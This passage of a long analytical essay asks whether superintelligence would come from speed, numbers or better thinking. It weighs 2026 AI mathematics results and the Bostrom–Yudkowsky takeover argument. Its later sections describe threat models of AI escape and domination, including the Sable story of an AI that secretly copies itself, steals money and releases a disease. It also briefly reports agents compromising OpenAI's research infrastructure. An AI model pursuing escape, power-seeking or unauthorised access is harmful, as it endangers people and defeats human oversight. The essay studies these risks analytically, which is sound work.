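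Repeated tries also use hardware that could do other work. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if good performance needs more computing per answer, a company can run fewer copies at once. Hardware that could run a million instances, each trying a problem once, could instead give 1,000 problems 1,000 tries each. A company's large collective may therefore become much smaller when the work is hard.

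Better training avoids part of this conflict. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes a company that uses equal amounts of computing to train and run its model. The company could double its output by running twice as many copies or, within limits, by doubling the training, because a better-trained model does more work with the same computing. Doing both would give about four times the output for twice the computing. The trade works over a few orders of magnitude before returns diminish.

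The price of a given result also falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, the o4-mini model needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same result. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. *From AGI to ASI* gives a more cautious estimate of a fourfold fall each year. At that rate, a million tries ten years from now would cost about as much as one does today.

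If prices kept falling, numbers would replace much more quality than they do today. But part of the fall in prices comes from better models. GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens than o4-mini because it wasted fewer, which is an improvement in the quality of its thinking. So falling prices don't show that numbers are replacing quality.

### Where the exchange stops

Some tasks seem to stay out of a model's reach however much computing it uses to answer. Epoch AI reports that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that were previously out of reach in this way, many of them long software projects set by the evaluation group METR. Epoch AI was discussing Ord's argument that this training works largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer chains of thought. Without that training, a model can write for ten times as long and get no further, much like the mind in Vinge's essay that ends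 up as a repeating tape loop.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve on tasks that a model can already do. By his reading of a chart that OpenAI published with o1, giving the model 100 times as much thinking raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would therefore take 10,000 times as much of this training. Epoch AI advises caution because the chart has few points and no numbers on one axis, and better training methods have probably appeared since. The general pattern seems more reliable than the 10,000-fold estimate. More thinking is the more efficient way to improve on problems already within a model's reach, and only a better model helps on the rest.

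It is difficult to know beforehand whether more attempts will solve a problem or whether it needs a more capable system, because a thousand failures look the same whether success is one try away or a billion. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, but the groundbreaking answers began to arrive only after it moved to a better base model.

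## What AI results in mathematics show

OpenAI's switch to a better base model suggests that its success with open problems came from something besides more tries. Mathematics is a good field for working out what that was, because Lean can check the proofs and we know roughly how long people had been trying to solve each problem.

### What would be evidence of quality

We can't tell from a correct proof of an old conjecture what kind of superiority produced it, because a mind like ours running very fast might have found the same proof, and so might a very large number of ordinary minds.

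The history of a problem helps show what kind of ability solved it. If dozens of specialists had worked on it for decades, a lot of ordinary thinking had already failed. The number of attempts matters too, because thousands of tries made up for low quality in the sampling experiments, and a model that succeeds on its first try doesn't need them. A proof that joins techniques from distant fields could come from broad knowledge, but a new concept is harder to explain that way. A proof that people still couldn't follow after years of effort would be evidence against Deutsch's view.

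### A distance problem from 1946

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Grids with well-chosen spacing do better, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could beat them by much. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage over these grids keeps growing as the number of points rises. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt had put AI at about the level of contest problems only four months earlier.

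Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, thought that most people had tried to prove Erdős right because they believed him. The model followed paths that they had dismissed. Bloom credited its success to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a huge range of techniques. In an email published in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded that such results don't make the models "smarter" than mathematicians. He compared them to the software that lets architects design more daring buildings.

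The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reported that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. OpenAI may therefore have succeeded partly by trying many Erdős problems until it solved one. The mathematician had the advantage of knowing that a disproof existed. Still, speed and memory can supply patience and broad knowledge, which seem enough to explain this case.

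Mistaken consensus explains less when experts had been looking in the right direction. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. They believed it was true, and in 2019 Aaronson wrote about a failed attempt to prove it. An AI proved it in November 2026, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

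### Four thousand problems and one prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Each group solved an open problem or made progress on one. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof. By one ranking that Mowshowitz cites in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the manuscripts covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

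When the papers came out, 127 of the solved problems had proofs that a computer could check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put the share at about 45% of the papers in November. The first figure counts problems and the second counts papers, and OpenAI had promised to keep adding proof code.

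OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The prompt told the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

If the model made one attempt at each problem, its average chance of making progress was about 9%. That is far above the one-in-a-thousand chances at which success depends mainly on making many attempts. But a single prompt could start many attempts. If each prompt started 100 independent runs and returned the best result, each run would need only a 0.1% chance of success to give the same 9%.

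The computing figure puts a loose limit on this. Three hours shared among 100 runs would leave less than two minutes for each, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. The limit is loose because an hour of ChatGPT Pro may involve several instances working at once, and a few results may have used far more computing than the average. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they could repeat the work with the released model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

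A single agent can also do a lot of searching by itself. Mowshowitz notes that the model spent much of its published reasoning checking its own work. It could therefore try an idea, find the mistake and try another without a second prompt. If it wrote 100 tokens a second, it would produce about a million tokens, or 800,000 words, in three hours. A mathematician who wrote 1,000 words of notes a day would need more than two years to write as much.

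Two years is still much less than the decades that many specialists had spent on some of these problems, so by this rough measure the model got further than people had with less thinking. But the comparison favors the model, because it could start from everything those specialists had published.

OpenAI didn't say which problems the model had failed to solve, or how it would do on a second attempt at those it had solved. If the model solved most of them again, luck would explain little of its success.

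The company's most famous earlier result needed far more resources. In September, the same model resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. That took a large swarm of agents 88 hours, and the computing reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Using many agents may have been essential there, though it seems to have mattered much less in October.

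One of the October results concerns multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which takes *n*³ multiplications if done in the obvious way. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n* to the power 2.81. Other researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.376 by 1990, but the next three decades of work lowered it only to 2.371. The model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 29 times as large as the one people had made since 1990. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared this result to Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which beat the world record by more than half a metre.

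The new method isn't practical yet, because its advantage appears only for enormous tables. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI also proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent, so even a better mind could not find a lower one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below one trillion, and a formula mathematicians use to estimate such totals is off by about 38,000. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit. For one trillion, the error would be below about 1.1 million.

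Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas, and speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November 2026, and the two main organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

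Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the goal is an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

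Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, the slopes studied in calculus. This works for polynomials but not for whole numbers, since a number like 7 has no derivative of this kind. The lack of one kept mathematicians from applying Stepanov's method to the original problem.

Alpöge says he found a substitute for the derivative, a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument. Claude then did technical work in areas that Alpöge has not yet mastered, and he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

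On this account, the proof fits Tao's second description, a new connection between areas. A person chose the approach and supplied the substitute for the derivative, and the model made the approach work. That is good evidence that the model's ability exceeded Alpöge's in the final stage, but the model didn't find the central idea alone. Their work together took months, so this wasn't a success in a few tries either.

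The age of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of quality superintelligence than it seems. Many experts had spent little time on the hypothesis directly because they saw no promising way to begin, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and AI's main contribution was speed.

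### Determinants and permanents

For a 2 × 2 table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern with more terms, and a 13 × 13 table has over six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Determinants can be computed quickly because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. We can therefore turn every number below the diagonal into zero and multiply the numbers on the diagonal. For a 13 × 13 table, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The method fails for permanents because the same subtraction can change them. For example, the table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row has determinant −2 and permanent 10. Subtracting three times the top row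 from the bottom row leaves the determinant at −2 but changes the permanent to −2.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Mathematicians write this as VP ≠ VNP, after two classes of calculation. Proving it means ruling out every possible method, including ones that nobody has thought of, so trying methods one after another isn't enough.

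In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that computing the permanent takes at least about *n*² × log log *n* steps. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that, of the ten results OpenAI published then, this one excited him most. But it was still far from showing that the number of steps grows faster than every fixed power of *n*.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a full proof. Anthropic's lower limit is roughly *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), leaving out a constant, and OpenAI's is a little weaker. Anthropic's exponent eventually passes any fixed number, but it grows so slowly that it reaches 3 only when *n* is about 530 billion. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps actually needed could lie anywhere in a very wide range (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

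The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in his field "for now". Tom Gur of Cambridge described the progress as unprecedented, and Varun Kanade of Oxford thought it could help with P ≠ NP, although that would probably need new approaches. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports both comments and says the two companies' proofs take different approaches.

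The two proofs were published about six hours apart, which is little evidence of when either model found its proof, because companies choose when to publish. But the two systems found different ways to reach an answer that people had sought for 47 years, and a lucky search by one of them would not explain that well.

### Knowing every technique

Broad knowledge might explain the harder cases if a large search doesn't. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, had worked on a question about games in which two players share quantum particles but cannot communicate. He wanted to know how fast the players' chance of winning every round falls when they play many rounds at once, if they sometimes lose a single round. An OpenAI model answered the question by starting where one of Yuen's papers had stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen guessed that the techniques it used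 to get past the limits of his approach were already known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields.

A well-read group could have assembled these techniques without any one member knowing them all, if the right people had talked to one another. A fast mind that had studied every field could have done the same. This part of the proof fits the view that quality is only speed and memory.

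Yuen also couldn't trace one step in the model's published reasoning, which goes straight from the problem statement to the mathematical object that makes the proof work. He called this a "leap of intuition." Choosing well among a vast number of combinations is the skill Pinker had in mind when he wrote that progress depends on more than raw speed. Aaronson has mocked commenters who think the models merely produce heaps of garbage by brute force for mathematicians to sift.

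The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest sign of a new concept. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting slightly closer to the best answer than today's methods do is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Goemans and Williamson's 88% guarantee for splitting a network is therefore the best possible for any fast method unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years.

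Moshkovitz is married to Aaronson, who quoted her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of writing information with enough redundancy to expose errors. It was neither of the two codes she would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a more natural proof exists. Her reaction suggests that the model did more than recombine known tools, although she had been reading the paper for only a few hours.

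The models have found better methods as well as proofs. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of conditions that can each be met in any of three ways. The algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Under exponential growth, each doubling of a computer's speed adds the same few variables to the largest problem it can solve in a given time, whereas with the new algorithms each doubling eventually adds more than the last.

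Gowers had earlier described AI's progress over the year as a rise in skill, from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. A thousand mediocre students working together would not usually match a top researcher. Judging by the October and November results, better insight is the best explanation for some proofs, while patience and breadth explain many others. Nothing so far shows that the insight is of a kind no human could have.

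### Whether people can follow the proofs

Mathematicians understand some of the AI proofs much better than others. For the distance problem, they found the key parts in a long transcript and rewrote them as a shorter proof in the usual style. In October, Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the proof achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and said that no human yet fully understands it.

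Lean gives certainty that a proof is correct without giving an understanding of it. Its checker only follows rules, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. A person who read one line of the proof every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to read all 17 million lines, and might still not know why the hypothesis is true.

However, the length is weak evidence of how deep the ideas are. Claude's translation of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September took 13 million lines, although number theorists have understood the proof since the 1990s. A proof of similar length may therefore also have an explanation that fits into a book, and Alpöge intends to write one.

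These facts fit Deutsch's view that people can understand anything explicable, but they are a weak test of it. The proofs are only weeks or months old, so if people don't understand them yet, that doesn't show that they can't. Understanding them would support Deutsch's view less than it seems to, because people chose all of these problems. A list of 4,000 open problems would never include truths that we couldn't even ask about.

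Some mathematicians fear that understanding will fall behind for a simpler reason, which is how AI companies release their results. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that these companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Better explanations could answer much of their complaint.

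### Beyond mathematics

Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the only mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI is more cautious, suggesting that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

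Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can check its reasoning entirely on a computer. After the October release, the economist Kevin Bryan advised AI companies to do the same for medicine, cancer and batteries as fast as possible. A model with excellent insight might propose a better cancer drug in three hours, but nobody could check the proposal in Lean.

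## Risk arguments that rest on far better minds

A plan for seizing power is even harder to check in advance than a cancer drug. Yet the best-known arguments that AI could end human control of the future assume that a machine could become far better than people at strategy, persuasion and invention, as well as mathematics. If machines could only become faster and more numerous, some of these arguments would fail and others would reach the same conclusion more slowly.

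The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the most famous of them the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems start to improve AI, which sets off an intelligence explosion and soon produces a superintelligence.
2. The first project to get there gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
3. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, a claim that Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.
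4. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
5. Unless people find precautions that work, humanity may therefore die out or permanently lose control of its future.

The premises draw on speed, numbers and quality to different degrees.

| Premise | What speed and numbers supply | What only quality supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | More research in each calendar year | Ideas for better minds that people could not find, if there are any |
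| Decisive strategic advantage | More thinking time than rivals have, and more instances to do the work | Plans and inventions that rivals could not anticipate |
| Any goal can go with any intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Most goals give reasons to seek power | Nothing beyond ordinary human planning | Nothing |

### Good's argument, one generation at a time

Chalmers split Good's case for an intelligence explosion into three premises. He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

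To get from AI to AI+, people need a method they can keep improving. Chalmers noted that brain emulation may not be one, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. A company with only emulations would have speed and numbers but not AI+, although he thought large clusters of fast emulations might find another route to it.

Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++ relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. At a gain of 10% per generation, reaching 100 times the starting level takes 49 generations. If each generation takes two years, the whole process takes 98 years. If speed also doubles with each generation, as in his combined explosion, it takes less than four. In this example, the quality gains determine the level reached, and the added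 speed shortens the time needed to reach it.

Diminishing returns could make the thesis false. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the last machine would be only about 21% more intelligent than the first designer. Chalmers considered this perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind, but he guessed that a 10% gain would usually bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He cited Alan Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average person was, he thought, relatively small but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

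Thorstad objects that Turing is a single example from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are different. Chalmers had an answer to the second point, because his argument also works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, provided that better programmers can build systems that program better still. He had no comparable answer about whether later generations would keep improving, which a single example from the 1930s can't show.

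If machines can gain only speed and numbers, Chalmers's argument fails outright, because he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. But he pointed out that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### Do good ideas run out?

Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement in an intelligence explosion as the design effort that goes into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. In one example, outside engineers make a constant effort that doubles the system's ability every 18 months. Then the system starts to contribute as much design work as they do, and its contribution grows with its ability. From that point, its ability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and, in the model, becomes infinite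 at 18 months.

Thorstad warns against extending such curves. A 1960 model closely fitted the past growth of the world's population, but it predicted an infinite population in 2026. He also argues that research usually gets harder because the easiest discoveries are made first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty.

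His main evidence about computing is the 18-fold rise in the research effort needed to keep chips improving. Bostrom's example assumes a constant effort, so Thorstad is right that history doesn't support it. He goes on to conclude that the record wouldn't support even exponential growth. For the chips themselves, the arithmetic points the other way. Each doubling of the number of transistors took about 15% more work than the one before. If the designers had been AI programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled the amount of thinking they could do. With 15% more work and 100% more thinking, each doubling takes only 57% as long as the last:

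2 years + 14 months + 8 months + … ≈ 4.7 years.

Solomonoff's speed explosion, which ignored diminishing returns, took four years. Returns that diminish at the historical rate would therefore delay a speed explosion by about eight months if thinking were the only work required. But someone also has to build the factories, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Physical limits are a much better reason than scarce ideas to expect a speed explosion in hardware to stop early.

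Thorstad also replies that more hardware doesn't bring proportionately more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anybody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing produced only steady gains.

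This is a strong objection to the claim that intelligence will explode, but it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The objection also does not apply to a speed explosion, because speed rises in proportion to hardware speed.

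### Researchers no better than ours

More recent versions of the argument often leave out new chips and the word "intelligence". In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that do all the work of AI researchers and improve only software. More efficient software lets a company run more of these systems on the same hardware, and they then improve the software further.

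Whether this speeds up or dies down depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles, a number usually written *r*. If *r* is 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and if *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence favoured a value somewhat above 1 but considered it very uncertain. The chip figures correspond to an *r* of about 5, but nobody knows whether software will behave like chips.

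The researchers in this version could be only as good as today's human ones, so an intelligence explosion could start with speed and numbers alone. Whether it would produce better minds is less certain. That depends on whether these researchers can find designs for them, as human researchers have been doing for decades. Otherwise, they would produce only faster and more efficient copies of themselves, until the hardware could run no more.

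Experiments may slow this down. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million researchers sharing the same chips can't run a million times as many tests. Better judgement about which tests to run would help, but AI research agents have been slowest to acquire that ability.

### What OpenAI measured

Thorstad's remaining objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 99% of the work.

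OpenAI now publishes figures on how close its research is to this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in the research division worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

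*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up under the same main title, reports how often agents completed tasks without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

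If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The researchers' own valuation of the agents is similar. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Six people with agents would then be worth about as much as ten without, a gain of two-thirds per person. Neither figure measures how fast research actually went, and both come from people with an interest in the result.

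The effect on the models seems smaller so far. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, 17% faster than Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. But most of the growth in agent use came after May, and better research takes months to reach a finished model. OpenAI's loss on its own code fell sharply in 2026 after years of little change, which could be an early sign of a larger effect.

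People still supplied most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's staff credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) mentions that agents still struggle to plan experiments and that their work often contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

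These agents are fast and numerous, but their research judgement is still worse than that of the people who use them. Their modest effect therefore doesn't show what the same number of agents would achieve if each had the judgement of a good human researcher.

### Google's missing speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, although AI wrote more than 75% of its production code (iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). The company drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Agents handled 11.9% of code changes from start to finish in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

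Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the data couldn't rule out chance. The finding of "no significant acceleration" therefore leaves open whether progress sped up. The company credited the strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more investment and computing, so even if the acceleration was real, AI researchers may not have caused it.

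A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, saying in an interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The October figures deserve more weight than his remark because they came from an attempt to measure the effect. But they cover an earlier period, so both accounts could be right if the effect grew quickly in the autumn. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months.

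In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and he finds the gap between forecasts and actual use widening. His comparison is good evidence that an intelligence explosion is not already under way. It is weaker evidence about what happens once the last bottlenecks are removed, because under Amdahl's law most of the speed-up comes at the end. Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace, and so does going from 98% to 99%.

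People can also decide to slow down. Chalmers thought that unwillingness to build such systems, or efforts to prevent them, would be more likely than any technical limit to stop an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further restrictions, and computing for its strongest class of models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, and the added computing there offset about 85% of the drop. A pause on one class of model at one company may therefore slow research much less than it seems to.

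### From a lead to domination

Bostrom's argument depends on the explosion being quick as well as large. In earlier technological races, the runner-up was usually months or years behind. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. If an explosion lasts days or weeks, a leader with that kind of head start will finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts a decade, several projects will go through it at the same time.

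A six-month lead puts the leader about 19% ahead if abilities double every two years, but 64 times ahead if they double every month. Speed and numbers can create a gap like this without any improvement in quality, as long as they keep growing.

Bostrom's argument that the lead could become domination relied on six "cognitive superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving one's own intelligence. He thought a system with the last of these could use it to acquire the rest. The work of hacking and making money is easy to divide among many instances, and success is easy to recognise. Strategy and manipulation are closer to the hard-to-check problems he reserved for quality superintelligence.

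In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks this focus on the mind is a mistake. He distinguishes a "central system", which decides, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories or words. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and about a million people died in two years without a war. He could not have done this with the same brain in Switzerland. A new superintelligence would also have to start with the systems that already exist. If its plan needed the DNA sequence of every human, or a transmitter every thousand feet around the world, it would have to wait until these existed, and people could use the delay to stop it.

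Sotos also tried to measure the added danger. If 3,000 people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median time until collapse would be 231 years. Adding one more such agent would shorten it by only 28 days. He also considered a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and argued that giving 50,000 people the ability to do so would be equally dangerous and is more likely to happen. But if that machine joined his original 3,000 people, the median time would fall to about 13 years. His conclusion therefore holds only if tens of thousands of people get that ability before such a machine exists.

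His point about waiting is stronger, especially for speed superintelligence. A mind that thinks ten thousand times faster still has to wait for the factory, while one with better judgement could find a plan that needs no factory. Without quality superintelligence, then, Bostrom's route to domination becomes slower and less certain but remains possible. Thorstad draws a similar conclusion about arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion, such as Carlsmith's, which relies on ordinary abilities like hacking and raising money. He thinks these arguments need more support to show that AI could get ahead of its rivals and that what it could do would amount to a permanent catastrophe. He points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not end humanity.

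### Strategies nobody would foresee

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put more weight on the quality of a plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it. Somebody who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to guess its moves, and an Aztec who had never seen a gun couldn't have predicted how the Spanish would use one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict with a superintelligence to be similar, so they don't consider it an objection that nobody can describe how the superintelligence would win.

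If this argument is right, defenders can't prepare by listing the ways an AI might attack, because the list won't include the attack that matters. No other well-known argument for AI risk depends as heavily on quality superintelligence.

The comparisons used in these arguments don't separate quality from speed. Chess programs beat people partly by examining millions of positions a second. Yudkowsky has imagined sending the design of an air conditioner back a thousand years to people who could build it but would be astonished when cold air came out. Those people didn't know the law relating pressure and temperature, which their descendants found by ordinary thinking and experiment. A mind like ours running ten thousand times faster could do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks, although the experiments would take longer.

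Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board, while war and politics involve a lot of luck and hidden information. Sotos adds that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about a hundred thousand people a year. These are good reasons to doubt that superior intelligence guarantees victory, but they don't show that its advantage would be small. Despite the deaths they cause, snakes have never taken anything that humanity as a whole was determined to keep.

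The book also includes a story about Sable, an AI that is not yet superintelligent when it escapes. Sable secretly runs copies of itself, steals money, recruits human helpers and releases an engineered disease, and only later becomes far more intelligent. None of its early moves is beyond a large, disciplined group of people. If quality superintelligence were unattainable, the first half of the story would still be possible, but the confident claim that humanity would lose to something it couldn't foresee would fail.

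### One word, two meanings

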